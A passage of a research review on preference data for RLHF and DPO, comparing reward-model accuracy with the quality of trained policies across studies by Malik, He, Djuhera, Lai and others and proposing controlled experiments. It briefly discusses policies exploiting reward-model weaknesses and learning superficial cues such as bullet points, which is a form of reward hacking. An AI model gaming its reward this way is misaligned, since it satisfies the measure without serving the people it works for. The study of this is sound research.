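The policy scores may be flat partly because of the set-up. Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint across a variety of training settings, so a reward model that works only briefly or only with careful tuning can look as good as a more reliable one. The policies may also have reached the limit of this training recipe, since DPO on the Tülu data gave a similar score of 60.3.

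The Llama-based reward models gave the most puzzling results. They had the highest benchmark scores and were the best of all 17 at picking among 16 answers, but PPO with them barely improved the policy, and a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. A Tülu model wrote the 16 answers, so the reward models could evidently rank the starting policy's outputs. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. Low reward variance could also explain the results, because picking the best answer requires only a correct ranking, while PPO requires separation between scores. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

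The most direct comparison of datasets is between the reward models built on Tülu-3-8B-SFT and trained on a single data source. Six used the Tülu mix, with 270,000 pairs, and two used the Skywork mix, with 80,000. The Skywork models averaged about 66 on RewardBench 2 and the Tülu models about 57, but the policies trained with them averaged 57.8 for Skywork and 60.1 for Tülu. Training reward models on both mixes raised the RewardBench 2 score well above that of the Tülu mix alone but left the policy score unchanged.

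Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal to prompts, because PPO used prompts from the Tülu mix. The Tülu mix is also larger and contains answers from the starting policy. The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only two Skywork models, but the comparison shows that ranking two real datasets by accuracy can put them in the wrong order.

Accuracy was a much better guide to best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on seven benchmarks. This agrees with a proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. However, the test conditions were favourable, because Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak model to write the answers. They chose it because stronger models' answers varied too little in quality for selecting among them to matter.

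### Checking reward models against human votes

Unlike the studies by Razin and Malik, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people what they thought of the policies, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), measures reward models with 12 metrics in 12 domains. Its announcement, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, lists 16,038 human-labelled pairs and a further 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

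To find out which metrics matter, the team used each of nine reward models to tune a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to LMArena, whose website collects votes on chatbots, the training data came from a common pool of 8,000 prompts and 128,000 answers by the untuned model. Visitors to the site then cast 12,190 votes on the tuned policies, or about 1,350 per policy, which is enough to measure a win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points.

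The number of reward models limits the evidence more than the number of votes does. With nine policies, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Twelve metrics in twelve domains allow up to 144 comparisons, and about seven would pass this test by chance even if no metric were related to policy quality. A metric selected as the best predictor from these comparisons needs to be confirmed on a new set of reward models.

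*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policies also learned through DPO on a fixed set of answers. In this setup the reward model scores each answer once, so the policy cannot search for answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Malik's results suggest that this difference matters. The three Llama-based reward models also had the highest scores of all 17 on PPE's correctness test, but their policies still did poorly under PPO.

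### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues studied judges that write out their reasoning before naming the better answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example). The team used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy by reinforcement learning, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

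They attribute the difference to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons. In their example, a user froze during a presentation and feels terrible. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer for its bullet points gets the label right, but a policy trained on its verdicts can learn to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

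Their stricter measure, the fidelity score, counts a verdict only if both the label and the reasoning are right. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reasoning matched them. Across seven judges, this measure predicted the average quality of the tuned policies far better than label accuracy did:

| Correlation with policy quality | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
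|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, all seven judges | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity score, all seven judges | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The last two rows exclude the single collapsed policy and are calculated from the published scores of the other six judges. The fidelity score is still the best predictor, but label accuracy is no longer a poor one, so the contrast depends partly on that one policy. Six judges are too few to say more. They also all derive from Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, and all were used to train the same policy.

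Comparisons between versions of the same judge are more informative. Rewarding the 8B judge only for correct labels raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy it trained scored 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 achieved with the original judge. Rewarding it for correct reasoning as well produced a similar accuracy, 89.8%, but raised the policy's score to 59.7. The fidelity score does not always predict policy quality either. Training the 14B judge on labels alone lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5 to 40.1, yet its policy scored 0.3 points higher than the original judge's.

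An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, with no reasoning to check. But the problem Lai and colleagues describe also affects ordinary preference data, because a reward model can learn the right ranking from a misleading clue. In Curci and colleagues' datasets, for example, formatting revealed which answers came from the stronger model.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, which requires comparing answers to different prompts. Accuracy does not measure this ability, because both answers in each test pair respond to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss also leaves the overall level of the scores for each prompt undetermined.

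Suppose that people rate two answers to one prompt 4 and 3, and two answers to another prompt 2 and 1. If a reward model gives exactly these scores, a developer who keeps the top-scoring half of the answers will keep those rated 4 and 3. A second reward model that scores both pairs 1 and 0 also ranks each pair correctly, so its accuracy is also 100%, but the developer would then keep the answers rated 4 and 2. The average rating of the kept answers falls from 3.5 to 3.

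*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared Qwen3 reward models trained on HelpSteer ratings. One version learned both the differences between answers to a prompt and the average rating of each prompt's answers, while another learned only the differences. With 1.7 billion parameters, the differences-only version ranked answers to the same prompt more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each version selected the 30% of all answers it scored highest, people had rated the differences-only version's selection 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. This gap appeared with all five random seeds and in a smaller model.

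In a preliminary test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, better ratings for the selected data did not demonstrably lead to a better policy. They filtered the same pool in two ways, once by the original scores and once by the scores minus each prompt's average. Subtracting the average had lowered the quality of selected answers in their other tests. The two selections overlapped little, but two judges found the policies trained on them with DPO equally good. Those judges often changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

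### What accuracy can establish about a dataset

Very low accuracy is a reliable warning of a poor policy. Malik's three reward models trained with flipped labels scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. A developer can therefore use accuracy to reject a dataset with badly wrong labels. If the developer plans to use best-of-N sampling, accuracy is also a good basis for choosing among the remaining datasets.

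Small accuracy differences between reasonably accurate reward models are weak evidence of how well they will work for reinforcement learning. Many dataset comparisons rely on gains of 1 to 4 points, but differences of up to 19 points made no visible difference to Malik's policies. *AIR* found that a judge that ranked lower as a reward model labelled data that produced better policies. Datasets that produce equally accurate reward models may also differ in quality, as Lin and colleagues' wide-margin subsets showed. In Wu's experiment, swapping labels also shrank the score margins. If the margins shrink unevenly across prompts, normalization will not undo the effect, and noisy labels may slow RLHF more than accuracy suggests.

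The data used to measure a reward model's accuracy seems to matter as much as the accuracy itself. The test closest to the reward model's actual task is comparing pairs of the policy's own answers to the prompts that training will use. These pairs need new labels for each policy, which makes the shortcut much less appealing, but Razin and colleagues could estimate both accuracy and reward variance from a few hundred prompts.

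A decisive experiment would vary accuracy and score separation independently. Researchers could train reward models on datasets that differ in one property at a time, such as label noise or the source of the answers. They would then copy each model, keeping its ranking of answers but compressing or stretching its scores on some prompts. They would use each reward model to tune starting policies from several families, with and without normalizing scores within each prompt, and fix the stopping point in advance. They would evaluate the policies with human judges or answer keys, since another reward model may share the errors under study.

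The experiment would also need many more reward models than previous studies have used. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.87. With 50, the range narrows to 0.26 to 0.68, which would be enough to tell whether accuracy predicts policy quality at all, though not exactly how well.

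## Why experiments that vary several properties disagree

Researchers disagree about data properties even when they train similar models on similar prompts. For example, Pan and colleagues cite two earlier papers that favour a large gap between the two answers and two that favour a moderate one. Researchers disagree partly because a team that changes one property usually changes others too. A few teams have varied several properties within one set-up, which should make the results easier to compare.

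### Several properties tested on one policy

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested margins, answer scores, authorship, prompts and labelling methods on a single policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The policy and 16 other open models supplied the answers, mostly to prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each answer from 0 to 9. For each test, the team built datasets of 30,000 pairs, trained the policy on each with DPO, and compared the results on six benchmarks.

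| Property | Best setting | Compared with | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 or 3 points | 1 point | 1.29 |
| Margin | 2 or 3 points | 4 points or more | 5.42 |
| Score of the chosen answer | 8 or 9 | 6 or lower | 9.35 |
| Authors | one on-policy answer, one off-policy | off-policy only | 1.38 |
| Authors | one on-policy answer, one off-policy | on-policy only | 2.56 |
| Prompts | answers with similar scores | prompts that two language models rated excellent | 2.2 |
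| Labeller | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Skywork reward model | 1.4 |

Wide margins lowered scores most on Arena-Hard, where the results were 11.8 points below those for moderate margins, compared with only 0.2 points below for small margins. The test of answer scores kept the distribution of margins the same, so wider margins can't explain the 9-point lead of high-scoring pairs.

In the labelling comparison, the more accurate model also produced the worse policy. Skywork scored 94.3 on RewardBench and Llama scored 84.0, but Llama's labels led to the better policy on every benchmark. Llama's labels worked best when its instructions were simple. The policy averaged 43.5 when Llama scored one answer at a time, 41.5 when it saw both answers together, and 40.3 when it also followed a detailed checklist. Averaging five sampled scores per answer should reduce noise, but it lowered the policy's score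 by 1.9 points. This may be because whole-number scores leave close answers tied, whereas averaging turns those ties into pairs with tiny score gaps.

Mixing answers from the policy and other models helped only when both sources appeared among both the chosen and the rejected answers. These mixed pairs averaged 29.4 on three of the benchmarks. The average was 23.4 when the policy wrote every chosen answer and other models wrote every rejected one, and 15.9 when other models wrote the chosen answers and the policy wrote the rejected ones. He et al. call the last result a catastrophic collapse, but the policy started at 16.9, so it mostly failed to improve. They suspect that the policy learned to recognize which model wrote an answer, much as formatting revealed the author in Curci et al.'s data.

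Pan and colleagues used the same starting policy as He and colleagues and a similar setup, and did about as well as with plain imitation. But their policy generated new rejected answers throughout training, while He and colleagues used answers it had generated beforehand. A fixed set of rejected answers may keep pushing the policy away from patterns it no longer produces. Testing both methods with the same chosen answers would show whether this is the cause.

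He and colleagues also combined their findings in a dataset of 14,000 pairs. Starting from ordinary pairs, they added one change at a time, and the average rose from 40.4 to 45.7:

| Change, in the order added | Gain |
|---|---|
| Score answers one at a time | 1.78 |
| Moderate margins | 0.45 |
| Higher answer scores | 1.36 |
| Mixed authors | 0.65 |
| Prompts whose answers have similar scores | 1.07 |

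The study tested each change only on top of the earlier ones, so adding them in a different order could give different gains. The main findings about pairs held when Qwen2.5-72B replaced Llama as the labeller. The policy and the training algorithm stayed the same throughout, so the study can't show whether the findings depend on them.

### How worse chosen answers can still help

The results of He and of Pan suggest that good chosen answers are essential, yet Geng and colleagues improved policies with chosen answers worse than the policies' own. An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose every answer to a prompt is poor, fair or good, worth 1, 2 or 3 points. With $\beta = 1$, Pan and colleagues' formula multiplies the first row of the table by the ratio in the fourth row and rescales the result to sum to one, which gives the policy in the last row.

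| | Poor | Fair | Good | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Chosen answers | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.65 |
| Rejected answers | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 0.71 | 1.40 | 3.00 | – |
| Policy after DPO | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 2.56 |

Only 15% of the chosen answers are good, but good answers are three times as common among the chosen as among the rejected, so DPO makes good answers more likely. The policy's score rises from 2.20 to 2.56 points, but it would fall to 1.65 if the policy imitated the chosen answers perfectly.

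Weak chosen answers can be useful, but better ones would help more. If the chosen answers had the same mix as the reference model's own answers, and the rejected ones stayed as they are, the policy would write the good answer 82% of the time and average 2.81 points.

The example shows that the findings are compatible, not that real training works this way. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the value He and colleagues used, the ideal policy would write the good answer more than 99.9% of the time, which no real training run would achieve. The formula also treats answers as unrelated, but in Geng's experiment with headings, the policy came to write answers with far more headings than any in the data, which requires generalizing from one answer to another.

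The example also doesn't explain why high-scoring pairs do better when the gap stays the same. Suppose the chosen answers have the reference model's mix and the rejected ones are 35% poor, 40% fair and 25% good, which keeps the average gap at 0.30 points. The ideal policy then averages 2.46 points, slightly less than with the weaker pairs. The large lead of high-scoring pairs in real training probably comes from something the formula leaves out, such as what a policy learns from the wording of a limited number of answers.

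### Five public datasets under one recipe

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared existing datasets instead of building new ones. They trained eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each of five public datasets, using DPO with fixed settings for each model, and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks, none of which needs a judge. The table gives the averages for two of the models. The "filtered" columns leave out pairs in which the reward model FsfairX gave the rejected answer the higher score.

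| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, filtered | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.1 | – | 56.6 | – |
| TuluDPO (the Tülu 3 preference data) | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

TuluDPO gave the best average for all eight models. Every run used the same recipe but trained on the whole dataset, so the comparison did not control for size. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs, more than four times as many as UltraFeedback, and so provided far more training updates. Training on equal-sized samples would show how much of its lead comes from size.

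An average also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Code-Preference-Pairs came last for Llama, but it gave that model its best score on HumanEval, a programming test (70.7, against 67.2 with TuluDPO). It lowered Llama's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. A developer of a coding assistant and a developer of a general chatbot could correctly rank these datasets in opposite orders.

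FsfairX's rankings differed from the labels on 20 to 30% of the pairs in four of the datasets. Dropping those pairs raised scores in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Yet when Djuhera and colleagues pooled the five datasets and applied only this filter, Llama scored 51.7 and Qwen 57.8, well below their scores with unfiltered TuluDPO. Filtering the pool only by prompt quality did not beat TuluDPO either. The team then combined several filters with a rule that restored underrepresented tasks. With the resulting 190,000 pairs, called UltraMix, Llama scored 56.0 and Qwen 62.1.

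The team concludes that no single filter is enough. However, the filtered pool differs from TuluDPO in its sources and task mix as well as in filtering. Llama scored 13.8 on MATH with the filtered pool and 22.7 with TuluDPO, which suggests that the task mix matters. A fairer baseline is a random sample of the unfiltered pool with the same number of pairs as the filtered version.

A late step in building UltraMix appears to have changed two things at once. The team added 3,000 pairs, mostly to strengthen instruction following, and Llama's average rose from 55.4 to 56.0. But the published proportions imply that the number of UltraFeedback pairs fell from about 17,000 to 8,000 in the same step, perhaps because the team removed duplicate prompts again. The new pairs may therefore not account for the whole gain.

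### When random pairs beat the best against the worst

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* compares two common ways to make preference pairs from a policy's own answers. In both, the policy generates six answers to each prompt and the reward model ArmoRM scores them. One method pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The other picks two answers at random and labels the higher-scoring one as chosen.

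If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between best and worst is on average 2.2 times as wide as the gap in a random pair. The chosen answer is also better, at 1.27 standard deviations above the policy's average instead of 0.56. Those who favour wide gaps and those who favour good chosen answers should therefore both expect the best-against-worst pairs to win. The table gives the average ArmoRM score of the trained policies' answers to new prompts:

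| Policy, prompts and algorithm | Best against worst | Random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air, DPO | 0.1761 | 0.1804 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback, DPO | 0.1491 | 0.1485 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air, DPO | 0.1820 | 0.1810 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air, SimPO | 0.1704 | 0.1807 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback, DPO | 0.1484 | 0.1458 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback, SimPO | 0.1450 | 0.1431 |

On Magpie-Air, a set of synthetic prompts, Llama trained with DPO did clearly better with random pairs than with best-against-worst pairs. Its gain over its starting score of 0.1519 was 18% larger with random pairs. On the same prompts, Mistral did slightly better with best-against-worst pairs under DPO but much better with random pairs under SimPO, so changing only the algorithm reversed the order for Mistral.

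Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each configuration only once. They repeated the evaluation three times, but repeating the training would have cost too much. Correcting the scores for answer length also reduced the advantage Llama gained from random pairs, from 0.0043 to 0.0010.

Melikidze and colleagues found a large advantage for best-against-worst pairs, but their answers came from 30 models. Six answers from one policy probably differ less in quality, so the reward model's quirks may have more effect on which ones score highest and lowest. Random pairs also include middling answers, which best-against-worst pairs leave out. To separate these explanations, researchers could train the same policy on best-against-worst pairs and on random pairs, making each kind from six answers by one model and then from six answers by six models.

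### Properties that move together

An experiment can't change just one of the chosen score, the rejected score and the margin, because any two of them determine the third. Two teams both speak of the effect of quality but changed different things. Pan and colleagues widened the margin by making the rejected answers worse while keeping the chosen answers the same. He and colleagues raised the chosen score at a constant margin, which meant raising the rejected score too.

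He's test of margins did not hold the answers' scores fixed. On a scale from 0 to 9, a margin of 4 or more means the rejected answer scores at most 5, while most of the models in the pool averaged between 6 and 7. Wide-margin pairs therefore contain unusually bad rejected answers, and the harm may come from those answers rather than from the margin itself.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) found that better prompts raise the quality of both the best and the worst answers a model samples, and Djuhera et al. found that chosen answers score higher when the prompt is better. A developer who keeps only high-scoring answers will therefore also tend to keep better prompts. He et al. describe matching the margins in their test of answer scores, but not the prompts, so part of the 9-point lead may come from differences in the prompts.

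Two of He's findings may largely be the same finding. The team called a prompt low-variance if the scores of five answers to it had a variance of at most 1.5. If two of the five scores are 4 points apart, the variance is at least 1.6, even when the other three lie halfway between them. Choosing low-variance prompts therefore excludes wide-margin pairs from those five answers, and the widest margins had already done badly in the margin test.

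Prompt difficulty can correlate with reward in opposite directions in different studies. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of each prompt, and found that answers to harder prompts scored higher. Xiao and colleagues found that the prompts GPT-4o rated as harder mostly drew answers with lower scores. The two teams used different reward models, and Djuhera's team scored answers from existing datasets while Xiao's scored the policy's own answers. Filtering for high rewards would therefore tend to keep hard prompts in Djuhera's study and remove them in Xiao's.

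A controlled experiment would treat the chosen and rejected scores as two separate variables and use the same prompts throughout. Researchers could collect answers that score 9, 7, 5 and 3 for every prompt and build four datasets from them:

| Dataset | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of a worse rejected answer, and comparing B with C would show the effect of a better chosen answer. A and C have the same gap between chosen and rejected answers, but at different levels of quality. Each dataset should also have the same mix of answer authors and similar differences in length, so that neither authorship nor length predicts the label.

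Prompts with answers at all four scores have high variance and may be unusual in other ways, which weakens the design. A second version with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 would cover more ordinary prompts, but only with narrower gaps. If the two versions disagreed, the best gap would depend on the prompt, so recommending a single margin would make little sense.

### Judges that share the selector's preferences

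When similar models select the data and judge the result, a policy can improve its score by learning their shared preferences, which may have inflated Pan's AlpacaEval gains. In He's study, GPT-4 models judged four of the six benchmarks, and the labeller was also a language model. As a rough check using the published scores, training on the final dataset instead of the ordinary pairs raised the policy's score by an average of 7.6 points on three benchmarks with GPT-4 judges (MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena-Hard), and by 1.9 points on LiveBench and the Eurus suite, which mostly check answers against a key.

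Llama and GPT-4 having similar preferences could explain this difference, but so could the type of task, since DPO on chat data usually changes performance on chat more than on mathematics. The comparison of labellers is harder to dismiss because Llama's labels also beat Skywork's on benchmarks with answer keys, so their advantage can't come only from Llama's similarity to GPT-4.

Djuhera's results are less exposed to this problem because their benchmarks don't use a judge, so the gains from filtering each dataset with FsfairX can't come from a judge with the same biases. FsfairX is still not an independent check on the labels, because its training data included UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets. It may have learned some of that dataset's errors, in which case the true error rate could be higher than the rate at which FsfairX disagrees with the labels.

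In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, ArmoRM both labelled the pairs and scored the policies in the comparison above. Picking the best and worst of six answers relies more on ArmoRM's scores than ranking two random answers does, so a bias shared by the labels and the evaluation would most likely favour the best-against-worst pairs. This makes it more interesting that policies trained on those pairs scored lower. The scores still don't show which policy people would prefer.

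To measure shared bias, researchers could have two judges from different model families each select a dataset from the same pool, train a policy on each dataset, and have both judges score both policies. Suppose each judge gives the policy trained on its own selection a win rate of 60% and the other policy 50%. The 10-point advantage then depends on which judge does the scoring, which suggests shared bias. If both judges score the same policy higher, bias shared between a judge and its own selection is a less likely explanation for the difference. Human votes and answer keys would still be necessary, since two language models can have the same bias.

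Oh and colleagues have published the code and settings for an experiment that crosses models, datasets, judges and random seeds, and other teams could adapt them. Adding win rates from judges that did not guide the training would require only new evaluations of the trained policies.

### Different policies, algorithms and settings

Differences between base models can't explain all of the conflicting results. Geng, Pan and He all started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and trained with DPO, but Geng found that widening gaps beyond a certain point brought no further gain, Pan found a small benefit from wider gaps, and He found that wide gaps did harm.

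These three results also use different scales. Geng's half-point threshold is an average over a dataset on a five-point scale, whereas He and colleagues sorted individual pairs on a scale from 0 to 9, and Pan and colleagues used reward-model scores, which have no fixed range. A gap that one team calls wide may be moderate for another. A first step would be to score all three sets of pairs with the same judges, which might remove some of the conflict without new training.

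*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* tuned a model that answers questions about images, using only pairs whose margin exceeded a minimum. Among these, the pairs with the widest margins gave an average score of 61.0, compared with 60.8 for randomly chosen pairs and 60.0 for those with the narrowest margins. The widest margins beat random ones by only 0.25 points, and the model and task are very different from He's, so this seems to be weak evidence against He's preference for moderate margins.

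Two runs of "DPO" may even use different losses. He and colleagues used the ordinary version with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Djuhera and colleagues divided each answer's log-probability by its length and used a $\beta$ of 5 for most models. For a 300-token answer, this is equivalent to an ordinary $\beta$ of 5/300, or about 0.017. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was therefore about six times weaker than in He and colleagues' runs, even though the stated $\beta$ was 50 times larger.

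Some experiments may disagree because of their training software, evaluation settings or tuning rather than their data. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* lists errors in popular training software, including one that kept models from learning to end their answers. It also reports that published AlpacaEval tests of the same Llama model used different sampling settings, because the benchmark does not prescribe any. When tuning, SimPO's developers tried four times as many settings for their own method as for DPO. A paper that copies its baseline from such a comparison may attribute to its data a gain that comes from tuning.

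To test whether the ranking of datasets depends on the policy or the algorithm, an experiment could train three policies from different families on each of the four datasets described above, with both DPO and SimPO. Every policy and algorithm would use exactly the same pairs from a given dataset. The experiment would try the same number of training settings for each combination and use five random seeds for the final runs. If dataset A beat dataset B for every policy and algorithm, developers could treat the result as a general rule. If the order changed between policies, they would have to repeat the test on their own model.

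That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 final runs. Djuhera and colleagues report 11 GPU-hours for one pass of an 8B model over TuluDPO. At that rate, a run on 30,000 pairs takes a little over one GPU-hour, and all 120 runs take only about 150. Searching for good settings, generating the answers and collecting human votes would cost more than the final runs.
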